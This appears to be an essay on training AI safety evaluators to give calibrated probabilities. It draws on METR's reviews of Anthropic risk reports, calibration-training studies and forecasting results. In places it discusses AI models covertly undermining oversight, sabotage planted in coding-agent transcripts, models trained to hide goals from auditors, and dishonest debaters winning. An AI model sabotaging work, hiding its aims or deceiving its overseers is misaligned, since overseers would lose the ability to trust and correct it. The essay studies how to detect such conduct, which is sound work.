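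Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 49% would both have ticked that box. Five people initially gave other answers. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 of the 16 were in the lowest band, and one never answered the question directly. METR pointed out that these answers were compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%, and recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. (It also doubted, from its own research on software developers, that staff give calibrated answers to such questions.)

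All three reviews use the same system, in which METR rates each major claim on whether the developer explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. METR agrees when it thinks strong evidence supports the claim, whether that evidence comes from the developer's report or from elsewhere. The system therefore separates how well the report supports a claim from whether the claim is true given all the evidence. An evaluator who could give only one confidence level could not have expressed METR's position in May.

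But two careful readers could take very different probabilities from any of these reviews. A reader who knows Directive 203 might take "very low" to mean "very unlikely", which the directive defines as at least 5%, while an engineer might use "very low" for anything under one in 10,000. Their figures would differ by a factor of at least 500. METR's conclusions do not specify a period either, and a 1% risk over the few months before a model's successor arrives is very different from a 1% risk over ten years.

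A higher risk rating can reflect greater uncertainty rather than a higher estimate of the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that its claims implied a very low risk from the dangers it had analysed, but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. For automated research, Anthropic responded to greater uncertainty by keeping the rating at "low" but with less conviction, according to a blog post about the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

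### Confidence in a whole safety case

It is harder to state confidence in a safety case than in a single claim, because a safety case combines many claims. Suppose that one depends on ten claims, all of which have to be true, and that an evaluator is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, so that learning that one is false tells her nothing about the others, the probability that all ten are true is

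$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

She would probably have signed off on every page, yet there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false. To be 95% sure that all ten are true, she would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

Real claims are seldom independent. If an evaluator gives each of ten claims a 95% chance of being true but does not know how they are related, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at once, because the ten 5% chances of error then add up.

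Usually some claims share an assumption. Suppose all ten assume that the model cannot hide what it is doing, and the evaluator is 96% sure of this. If the assumption is true, each claim is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. If it is false, all ten claims fail. She is still about 95% sure of each claim taken separately (0.96 × 0.99), but the chance that all ten are true rises to about 87% (0.96 × 0.99¹⁰).

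Dependence makes this kind of argument more likely to hold, but it makes backup safeguards more likely to fail together. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all three to fail. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they share the assumption in the last paragraph, all three fail whenever it is false, so the chance is at least 4%, or one in 25. An evaluator who multiplied the three figures without looking for a shared assumption would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

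Anthropic's August 2026 report contains an assumption of this kind. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine its oversight without detection. As thezvi notes, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend much of it on this claim.

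A 40% chance that the argument is flawed is not a 40% chance of disaster. Systems can be safe for reasons that their developers did not give, as METR concluded in May. To get from confidence in an argument to the likelihood of harm, the evaluator needs two more numbers: the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't. With a 60% chance that the argument is sound, a risk of 0.1% if it is and 2% if it is not, the overall risk is

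$$(0.6 \times 0.1\%) + (0.4 \times 2\%) = 0.86\%$$

More than 90% of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Safety cases contain a lot of detail about how small the risk is if their claims are true, but the evaluator may have to estimate the 2% herself.

Doubtful claims also don't all matter equally. In March, METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, but still agreed that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic had other reasons for its conclusion, including limits on the model's ability to carry out long plans. Multiplying probabilities is right only when the conclusion depends on every claim, so the evaluator has to work out the structure of the argument first.

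### Is a confidence level only a second probability?

Some people object that confidence levels are redundant, because an incident either happens or doesn't, so one probability covers all of an evaluator's uncertainty about it. They say that if she puts the chance of an incident at 2% but is only 70% sure of that figure, she should consider what the risk might be in the other 30% of cases, average across all the cases and report the result. The calculation that gave 0.86% used this method.

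This is correct when someone has to make a decision today about a single event. A manager who wants to minimise expected losses needs only the averaged probability. She should not add a margin for low confidence, because the evaluator has already included that uncertainty in the average. In practice, a reader who sees a rating like Anthropic's "low" for misalignment, and hears that the company is very uncertain, may count the uncertainty twice by raising the estimate again.

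Two evaluators can reasonably give the same probability but not be equally sure of it. Say Maya has seen a monitor miss 3 of 10 planted acts of sabotage, and Tom has seen it miss 30 of 100. Both put the chance that it misses the next one at 30%. It then misses five in a row. If each of them adds these to the earlier results, Maya moves to 8 in 15, or 53%, while Tom moves to 35 in 105, or 33%. Before those five tests, a manager would have had good reason to pay for more testing if she had only Maya's estimate and much less reason if she had only Tom's, but she could not have known this from the 30% alone.

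They also disagree about repeated events, even before they see any new evidence. Tom puts the chance that a saboteur gets past the monitor three times in a row at 2.9% (30/100 × 31/101 × 32/102), and Maya puts it at 4.5% (3/10 × 4/11 × 5/12). Maya's figure is higher because each miss would raise her estimate of the monitor's miss rate more than it would raise Tom's.

A confidence level tells the reader how far the probability is likely to move as evidence comes in, not whether the event will happen. Intelligence agencies have sometimes treated confidence separately from probability. The paper ODNI released describes a 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the trial, but the paper gives no reason.

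Likelihood and confidence are still related. The university's paper gives two examples about imaginary countries. It describes "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, as plausible. It describes "almost certainly", with low confidence, as nonsensical, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain. The same applies to very low estimates. "The risk is very low, but we have low confidence in this" makes sense only if there is a reason besides the weak evidence to think the risk is low, such as a long record of similar systems causing no harm. Without such a reason, the evaluator should raise her estimate until it matches what she knows.

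### What a trainee can learn to write

An evaluator can put all this into a few sentences by giving a probability, a range, the main evidence and what would change her mind. For the internal coding model in the first section, she might write:

> I think there is a 2% chance that this model causes a serious security incident inside the company before the end of 2027. I am 90% sure that another month of testing would leave my estimate between 0.5% and 6%. My main evidence is that the monitor caught 188 of the 200 acts of sabotage we planted. I have relied on the developer's statement that the monitor runs on every change. If the logs showed that more than 1% of changes had skipped it, I would raise my estimate to at least 5%. If the logs were complete and the monitor also caught new kinds of sabotage, I would lower it to 1%.

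The probability refers to a defined event and a date, so people can score it later. A trainer should keep asking what "serious" means until two people reading the definition would classify the same incidents the same way.

The range needs the most teaching, because a range around the probability of a single event has no obvious meaning. The trainee should use it to say where her estimate would probably end up after a specific investigation, as this one does. "Between 0.5% and 6%" cannot mean that the true answer lies in between, since the incident will either happen or not. The range must also be consistent with the probability in the middle. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that testing will bring her down to 1% and a 25% chance that it will take her up to 5%, her estimate today should be 2%, the weighted average of the two. If she says 2% but expects testing to raise her estimate on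 average, she should raise it now.

Trainers can check these ranges long before anyone knows whether an incident will occur. If 20 evaluations each include a 90% range and the follow-up work takes place, about 18 of the revised estimates should fall inside the original ranges. Ideally, a colleague who has not seen the original range makes the revised estimate, because the evaluator could cheat by refusing to change her mind. This check tests whether she knows how much she has yet to learn, but not whether 2% was right, and both colleagues could share the same mistake.

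The sentences on evidence should separate what she saw from what she assumed. ODNI requires analysts to make this distinction and to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. In the example, she observed the 188 catches but assumed the monitor's coverage, which a reader with access to the logs can check in an afternoon.

The last two sentences respond to METR's October 2025 request that Anthropic say which evidence would have changed the conclusion. Trainees tend to write "further evidence could alter this assessment", which is true of every assessment. A trainer should send that back until the trainee names an observation and the new number it would lead to. If METR's May review had followed this form, it might have put the risk at 2% based on the developer's evidence alone and 0.1% after adding METR's own tests and the months of public use. Those figures are invented, but any such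 pair would have shown readers how much of METR's agreement depended on evidence that Anthropic had not supplied.

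## Teaching calibration through practice and feedback

An evaluator can follow that format and still write 2% where she should have written 10%. Calibration training is meant to improve the number itself. The trainee answers questions with known answers, states how confident she is in each of her answers, finds out how often she was right, and tries again. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for organisations, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition.

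The argument for this kind of training has four premises:

1. People's errors of confidence are systematic, so a trainer can predict them.
2. Feedback corrects these errors.
3. Trainees gain a skill, the ability to tell when they should be more sure and when less. Their confidence does not simply drop across the board.
4. The skill transfers to questions unlike the ones they practised on.

An organisation that trains its safety evaluators on general knowledge relies on all four. The evidence is fairly good for the first two and much weaker for the other two.

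### A calibration course, step by step

Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy, sells an online course called Calibrated Probability Assessments. Kelly and Mandel (2024) independently tested the course and described it in detail in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Trainees work through six video modules at their own pace, usually in three to four hours.

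The training starts with a baseline test of ten true/false statements and ten questions about quantities. For a statement such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", the trainee answers true or false and gives her confidence, from 50% to 100%. For a question such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, she gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer.

She then gets two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives her the correct answers and her total score. Performance feedback compares her results with what her confidence implied, for example that she was 90% sure of ten answers and got seven right. With outcome feedback alone, she has to find that pattern herself. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an essay by someone who attended a webinar run by the same company, gives the example of a trainee who discovers that she is right only 65% of the time when she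 feels 80% sure. She then starts reporting 65% whenever she has that feeling.

Next, the trainee uses the equivalent-bet test to put a number on how confident she feels. She imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet that her answer is right, or she can spin a wheel that gives her a chance of winning equal to her stated confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she is less sure than she claimed and should lower her number. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference.

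Suppose a model has written instructions for making a toxic gas, and an evaluator says she is 90% sure that they would not work. She can check that figure by choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if a chemist tests the instructions and they fail, and the other pays $1,000 if she spins a wheel that wins 90% of the time. She prefers the wheel, so 90% is too high. When the wheel wins only 70% of the time, she prefers to bet on her own judgement, so 70% is too low. She has no preference when the wheel wins 80% of the time, so she writes 80%.

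To set a 90% range, an evaluator treats each end as a separate bet at 95%. Suppose she thinks a monitor will miss between 5 and 20 of 200 planted acts of sabotage. She compares a bet that it will miss no more than 20 with a spin of a wheel that wins 95% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she raises the top of the range to 30, then 40, until she is indifferent. She then tests the bottom the same way, lowering it if she prefers the wheel. This leaves a 5% chance that the answer is above the range and a 5% chance that it is below, so the range has a 90% chance of containing it.

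The bet exposes numbers given carelessly, but it cannot show whether an evaluator's confidence is justified. An evaluator who sincerely feels 95% sure, but is right 70% of the time, will still be indifferent at 95%. The test also requires a claim that somebody could settle, which rules out claims like "the remaining risk is very low".

When trainees test their ranges, most prefer the wheel but then do not widen their ranges enough. The instructors therefore tell trainees to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it. For the monitor, the evaluator might start with 0 to 150 missed acts. If she then adjusts too little, as people tend to, her final range will be too wide instead of too narrow.

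The next step is the premortem, which the course borrows from the psychologist Gary Klein. The trainee assumes that her answer is wrong, explains how that could have happened, and adjusts the answer. For example, she might imagine that the monitor missed 60 acts of sabotage. The testers might have split each act across several harmless-looking changes, or someone might have switched the monitor to a cheaper model. If either seems at all likely, she should extend her range.

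Trainees practise these steps on five more tests, which bring the total to 200 questions, and get both kinds of feedback after each. The pass marks are rough. On 20 true/false statements, the course counts trainees as not yet calibrated if their score is more than two away from the score their confidence implied. A perfectly calibrated person who was 75% sure of every answer would fail this test 19% of the time by chance. On 20 ranges given with 90% confidence, the course gives 17 to 19 as the usual score of a calibrated person and treats anything below 14 as a sign of overconfidence. But someone whose ranges contain the true value only 80% of the time would still score at least 14 on about nine attempts in ten.

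### Systematic errors that change direction

People usually give ranges that are much too narrow, as the second section described, and they also tend to be overconfident when they choose between two answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, asked 12 untrained people 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more inhabitants. Eleven of the 12 were overconfident. They claimed to be certain of 22% of their answers, and about 15% of those were wrong.

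However, ten of the same 12 people were underconfident on the easier half of the questions. Occupation also seems to matter. Kelly and Mandel report that an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident, and that related work found underconfidence was greatest where analysts were likely to face the most pressure to account for their forecasts.

Errors of confidence are therefore systematic, but a trainer can predict whether people will be overconfident or underconfident only if she knows how hard the questions are and who is answering them. Safety evaluators could well resemble the cautious analysts on some tasks and the overconfident volunteers on others. A trainer who assumes overconfidence without running the baseline test will give some of them the wrong advice.

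### What feedback corrects

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the two classic experiments. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions. After each session they received a calibration graph and several scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The second experiment used only three sessions and showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain.

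The type of feedback matters. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. According to Stone and Opel's summary, people who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mostly by becoming less overconfident, but those who received feedback on their resolution did not improve on any measure. The second result is not surprising, because telling someone that she can't pick the winners of football games does not show her how to pick them.

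Outcome feedback has less predictable effects. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people tried five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. In another experiment, seeing the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. The effect of outcome feedback therefore seems to depend on whether it shows trainees accurately how well they are doing.

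Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with teaching the subject itself. They showed 84 students, none of whom knew much about art, 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Then 29 students received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, 30 attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and 25 did an unrelated task. All 84 then judged another 100 slides. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

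| Measure | Performance feedback | Lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Correct answers, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, but it raised the students' confidence more than their knowledge, so they became much more overconfident on the easy slides. The lecture still produced better Brier scores than feedback on the hard slides, which were the only slides where either group improved significantly more than students who received neither. Stone and Opel recommend combining feedback with lectures. Like the students who heard the lecture,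 an evaluator who has just attended a briefing on virology has learned something but probably overestimates how much she knows.

The Good Judgment Project ran a much larger randomised test. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers forecast political and economic events in four yearly tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Each year had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took no more than about an hour. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models cautiously and watch for common biases.

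Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. A different course tested in the first year, on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions, did about as well, at 11%. Within each year, the trained forecasters were ahead from start to end, so the effect of an hour's teaching lasted most of a year. It is unclear how much longer it would have lasted, because returning volunteers stayed in the same group and the training changed each year.

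This is the best evidence that a short course can improve forecasts of real events. Forecasters in both groups could see their scores and rankings, so the experiment measured what teaching adds to feedback, not the effect of feedback itself. Practice and feedback alone seem to have helped little, as volunteers with a previous year's experience were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Perhaps the results arrived too slowly for people to learn much from them. Forecasters who made more updates per question did better, though they may simply have been more motivated.

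The researchers also left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so the results apply to people who persevered. They did not test the parts of the course separately, but trained forecasters who said they had compared a question with similar past events were more accurate than those who reported using none of the course's principles, which makes such comparisons the most promising part to teach.

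Studies generally find that performance feedback improves calibration, but it sometimes fails even when trainers provide it deliberately. Kelly and Mandel list a study of people predicting the results of cancer trials as one exception.

### A skill or a drop in confidence?

The trainee who reports 65% whenever she feels 80% sure is perfectly calibrated on questions like those she practised on. On an easier set, where she is right 90% of the time when she feels 80% sure, she is underconfident by 25 points. Before the training she would have been underconfident by only 10. She has learned to subtract 15 points, which helps only while the questions stay equally hard. A person with real skill would have noticed that the new questions were easier.

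An experiment that tests people only on tasks where they start out overconfident can't distinguish these two kinds of learning. Kelly and Mandel were able to distinguish them, largely by luck. They gave the Hubbard course to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, after an intelligence organisation that already used it asked for an investigation. About a week before the course, and again usually within a few days after it, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities. The researchers had matched the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity. They expected overconfidence on both tasks, but the analysts started out overconfident on the ranges and underconfident on the true/false questions.

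The course looks successful when the results are averaged over both tasks. Kelly and Mandel measured miscalibration as the gap, in either direction, between an analyst's confidence and the proportion of answers they got right. Miscalibration fell from 0.33 to 0.19, and average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1.

All of the improvement came from the ranges, where the effect was large, at about one standard deviation. On the true/false questions, miscalibration rose slightly, possibly by chance, and the analysts became significantly more underconfident. The overall figure of 1 point is close to zero because underconfidence on the true/false questions nearly cancels out overconfidence on the ranges. The published averages imply that after the course, the analysts were still underconfident by more than 11 points on the true/false questions, and fewer than 80% of their 90% ranges contained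 the true value.

The analysts also got slightly fewer true/false questions right after the course, 76% compared with 80% before. Their underconfidence grew, so their confidence must have fallen by more than this four-point drop in accuracy would justify. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident and did not make them better at judging when they were right.

Their study had no control group, so it cannot show how much the analysts would have changed just by taking the test twice. Retaking the test probably doesn't explain the large improvement on ranges, because Stone and Opel's untrained students changed only a little between tests. The shift on the true/false questions was about a third as large, so it is easier to doubt. The study also cannot show whether either change lasted, because half the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the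 course.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave the same 500 questions to two groups. One was 15 people from their training experiments, tested three months to a year after the training ended. The other was eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. All eight experts were underconfident, by 7 points on average, apparently because they had overcorrected for the overconfidence they had read about.

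The trained group had the best calibration of the three. They claimed certainty for only 10% of their answers, and 96% of those were correct, so they had not gone back to the untrained habit of claiming to be certain too often. (These were volunteers from an earlier study and not a random sample, so the comparison with the untrained group is rough.) But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also measured how far people's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions:

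$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average confidence on easy questions} - \text{average confidence on hard questions}}{\text{proportion correct on easy questions} - \text{proportion correct on hard questions}}$$

The score divides the drop in people's confidence by the drop in their accuracy as questions get harder, so someone whose confidence and accuracy fall equally scores 1. Untrained people averaged 0.37, trained people 0.30 and experts 0.60. At 0.37, a 20-point drop in accuracy would come with a drop of about 7 points in confidence. The trained and untrained groups did not differ significantly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group might have been the best calibrated only because the test happened to be about as hard as its training. They estimated that untrained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got 78% right, and trained people on one where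 they got 63% right. The training seems to have changed the difficulty at which people were well calibrated without making them better at noticing changes in difficulty.

The Good Judgment Project provides the main evidence on the other side. Its training reduced overconfidence and also improved resolution, which forecasters can't do just by lowering all their numbers. But the project taught people ways to think about the questions, such as looking up how often similar events had happened. They may therefore have become better at forecasting without becoming better at judging their own confidence, much as the art lecture helped students date paintings.

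### Does it transfer to other questions?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Two newer studies used practical subjects and had mixed results.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school. Each answered general knowledge questions by giving ranges they were meant to be 80% sure contained the true value. One group then received a calibration graph, an explanation and advice by email, and both groups answered more general knowledge questions and a set on petroleum engineering. On general knowledge, the proportion of the trained group's ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59%, still far below 80%. On petroleum engineering it was 50%, almost the same as for the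 untrained group.

About half of the improvement transferred when measured against the trained group's own starting point, but none did when measured against the untrained group. The comparison with the untrained group would normally be more trustworthy, but 72% of that group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The researchers also moved two people who had failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group. They suggest that the students did not recognise that a lesson about trivia applied to their own field. A trainer could test this explanation by telling students that the lesson applies to their field.

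*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2024) describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's generic training, which took under half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The analysis matched participants with similar characteristics. The researchers call the result a proof of concept because the effect was small, and they want further tests of how the app works.

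In Kelly and Mandel's study, the course used trivia on many subjects and the tests used only city populations, so the drop in confidence clearly transferred. If the analysts had also learned a skill, it should have transferred too, at least between two kinds of question about the same cities. But analysts who improved more on ranges did not improve more on true/false questions (the correlation was −0.06 for miscalibration and −0.10 for bias). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change between two 20-question tests is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation. Still, an employer should not take a good score on ranges as evidence that someone's yes/no judgements are calibrated.

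An organisation that wants calibrated judgements about malware tests should have people practise on malware tests with known answers, where it can find them.

### Occupations with fast feedback

Some people become well calibrated through their work. Kelly and Mandel name meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, all of whom quickly find out whether they were right. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and then faces a very similar question. Because she practises on weather forecasts, she doesn't have to transfer what she learned from trivia questions.

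Fast feedback also helps when many judgements depend on the same fact. Suppose an evaluator makes forty judgements that all depend on whether a certain test exaggerates what models can do. If she learns each answer before making the next judgement, she will soon discover that the test exaggerates and adjust. If she gets all the answers at the end, she may be badly wrong forty times, however carefully she thought. But two years after publishing the training experiments, Lichtenstein wrote with Kadane in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

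These occupations do not prove that fast feedback is enough to make people well calibrated. Bettors who misjudge their chances lose money and may give up, which leaves the better ones for researchers to study. Meteorologists also get explicit calibration training, as Stone and Opel point out, while most medical and clinical psychology programmes mainly teach subject knowledge. Kelly and Mandel cite a study in which students were still overconfident after thirteen class exams.

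Intelligence analysts seldom get quick feedback on their judgements. Among safety evaluators, raters of model outputs come closest to getting the quick feedback that meteorologists get, provided that a specialist reviews enough of their cases and the raters learn the results.

### Correcting errors in both directions

Kelly and Mandel acknowledge that an employer whose staff are all overconfident might still want a course that mostly lowers confidence. But lowering confidence isn't always cautious, because it moves every probability towards 50%. An evaluator who is rightly 97% sure that a model would help someone to build a weapon, but has learned to say 80%, gives a weaker warning. One who says 10% when the risk is 1% raises a false alarm.

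Part of the problem may be how courses present the subject. The Hubbard materials cover overconfidence far more than underconfidence. They include a warning that trainees will probably be overconfident and a table with two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The equivalent bet is the only technique in the course that works equally well in both directions. In the premortem, trainees look only for reasons to be less sure. A trainer could balance this by asking trainees who wrote 55% or 60% to assume their answer is right and explain why a specialist would have found it obvious.

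Trainers should also give separate feedback on easy and hard questions. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident in every answer, and gets 60% of the hard questions and 90% of the easy ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each, she is right 75% of the time, so a trainer who looks only at the total will tell her to lower her confidence by 5 points. She will then be 15 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Separate results would show her that she was 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 10 points underconfident on the easy ones, and she could start looking for signs that distinguish the two kinds.

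Kelly and Mandel suggest that teaching the dangers of both overconfidence and underconfidence might make courses more effective, but they did not test this. A convincing trial would randomly assign evaluators to this balanced training, ordinary training or none, then test them several months later on easy and hard questions in both formats. If balanced training taught a skill, confidence would rise on questions where people had been underconfident and fall where they had been overconfident.

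## Practising on AI safety questions when the answers are rarely known

Calibration training depends on telling people when they were wrong, and nobody can yet do that for the most important questions in AI safety. Trainers therefore have to use questions that somebody can answer, and hope that what evaluators learn from them carries over to the important ones.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, worked through this problem for debate, a method of checking AI systems. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The developer trains the systems to win, in the hope that the most convincing argument will be the true one. Whether the true argument wins depends on the judge. Irving and Askell guessed that there might be a threshold of judging ability, with debate correcting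 the mistakes of judges above it and magnifying those of judges below it, but they did not know which side most people were on.

Irving and Askell took encouragement from superforecasters, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project who for years made more accurate forecasts than their peers and many professionals. Superforecasters owed their accuracy partly to methods and careful practice, so Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Researchers would need to learn how well people judge without training, whether any test can identify good judges, and whether practice or formal training improves people's judgement. Irving and Askell also considered it essential to learn whether people who judge well in one field do so in another. If the skill does not carry over between two fields with known answers, there is little reason to trust it in a field without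 known answers.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed starting in simple fields where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then moving to harder ones. In an early prototype, two people looked at a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, with one of them lying. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each player 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, since people are slow at inventing details. A judge who learned this trick would score very well but be helpless against an AI system that lies fluently. In a more realistic trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed.

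The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists open problems about human judges in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. These include whether raters do better with more time, whether they can learn how much time to spend on a case, which questions they should put to a model to find out if its answer is right, and whether to give confident raters more weight. The agenda notes that dishonest debaters in earlier experiments could win with ambiguous wording or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. More recent experiments with human debaters have not included a proposed remedy, a form of cross-examination.

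### Planted flaws

A seeded item is a practice case whose correct answer the organisers know but the evaluator does not, usually because they planted it. The organisers can insert sabotage into the record of a coding agent's work, or put a false assumption in a safety case. In alignment-auditing exercises, they train a model to pursue a hidden aim and ask auditors to find it.

Seeded items give evaluators feedback on something close to their real work. Evaluators also learn from them how far an unsuccessful search should lower their estimates, which they can hardly learn any other way. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that a transcript contains sabotage, searches for an hour and finds nothing. She should lower her estimate to about 6% if searches like hers find 80% of planted sabotage, but only to about 21% if they find 20%. She can estimate that detection rate from her record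 on seeded items.

The answer key shows which transcripts contain planted flaws, but the organisers don't know that the other transcripts are free of flaws. An evaluator who finds a real fault that nobody planted will lose points unless a specialist checks the apparent false alarms. Trainees may also learn to recognise the habits of whoever wrote the flaws. If one engineer planted all the sabotage and always hid it in long functions, trainees will become suspicious of long functions.

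Practice sets are most misleading about how common flaws are. Suppose an evaluator flags 90% of sabotaged transcripts and 10% of clean ones. If half of the practice transcripts contain sabotage, 90% of those she flags will contain it, and she will learn from feedback to write "90%" beside them. If only 1% of the transcripts she sees at work contain sabotage, about 8% of those she flags will contain it, and "90%" will be far too high.

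Trainers can teach evaluators to use odds to adjust for sabotage being rarer on the job than in practice. If an evaluator flags 90% of sabotaged work and 10% of sound work, her flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by nine. In a practice set where the starting odds are 1 to 1, they become 9 to 1, or 90%. On a job where they are 1 to 99, they become 9 to 99, or about 8%. But she may also catch fewer flaws when they are rare. AISI expects that nearly all the material human auditors see will be fine, and wants research on how to keep their attention from slipping. Part of the practice therefore has to include long stretches of material without flaws.

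A second team should write flaws of a kind trainees have never seen, to test whether the skill transfers. Trainees might practise on code that weakens a password check, then look for attempts to corrupt the data a company will use to train its next model. If trained evaluators do no better than untrained ones on the new kind of flaw, they have only learned to recognise the old kind.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

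Evaluators can practise by forecasting the results of AI evaluations, which come out all the time and don't have to be planted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the longest software task that AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, compared with a baseline of 1.5, and the forecasters should learn the result early in 2027. An evaluator who makes forty such forecasts a year will get her first real feedback within months, on a subject she needs to understand anyway.

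The largest published set of results comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
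| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were good. The forecasters did worse on revenue, although they expected rapid progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The SWE-bench forecast may have looked too high partly because of faulty tests. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

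The same people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to measure skill, but they illustrate how such questions can mislead. According to Epoch AI, forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise to create such weapons, and some also overestimated how reluctant OpenAI would be to report an increase. The second mistake was about the company rather than biology, and a score doesn't show which one a forecaster made. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

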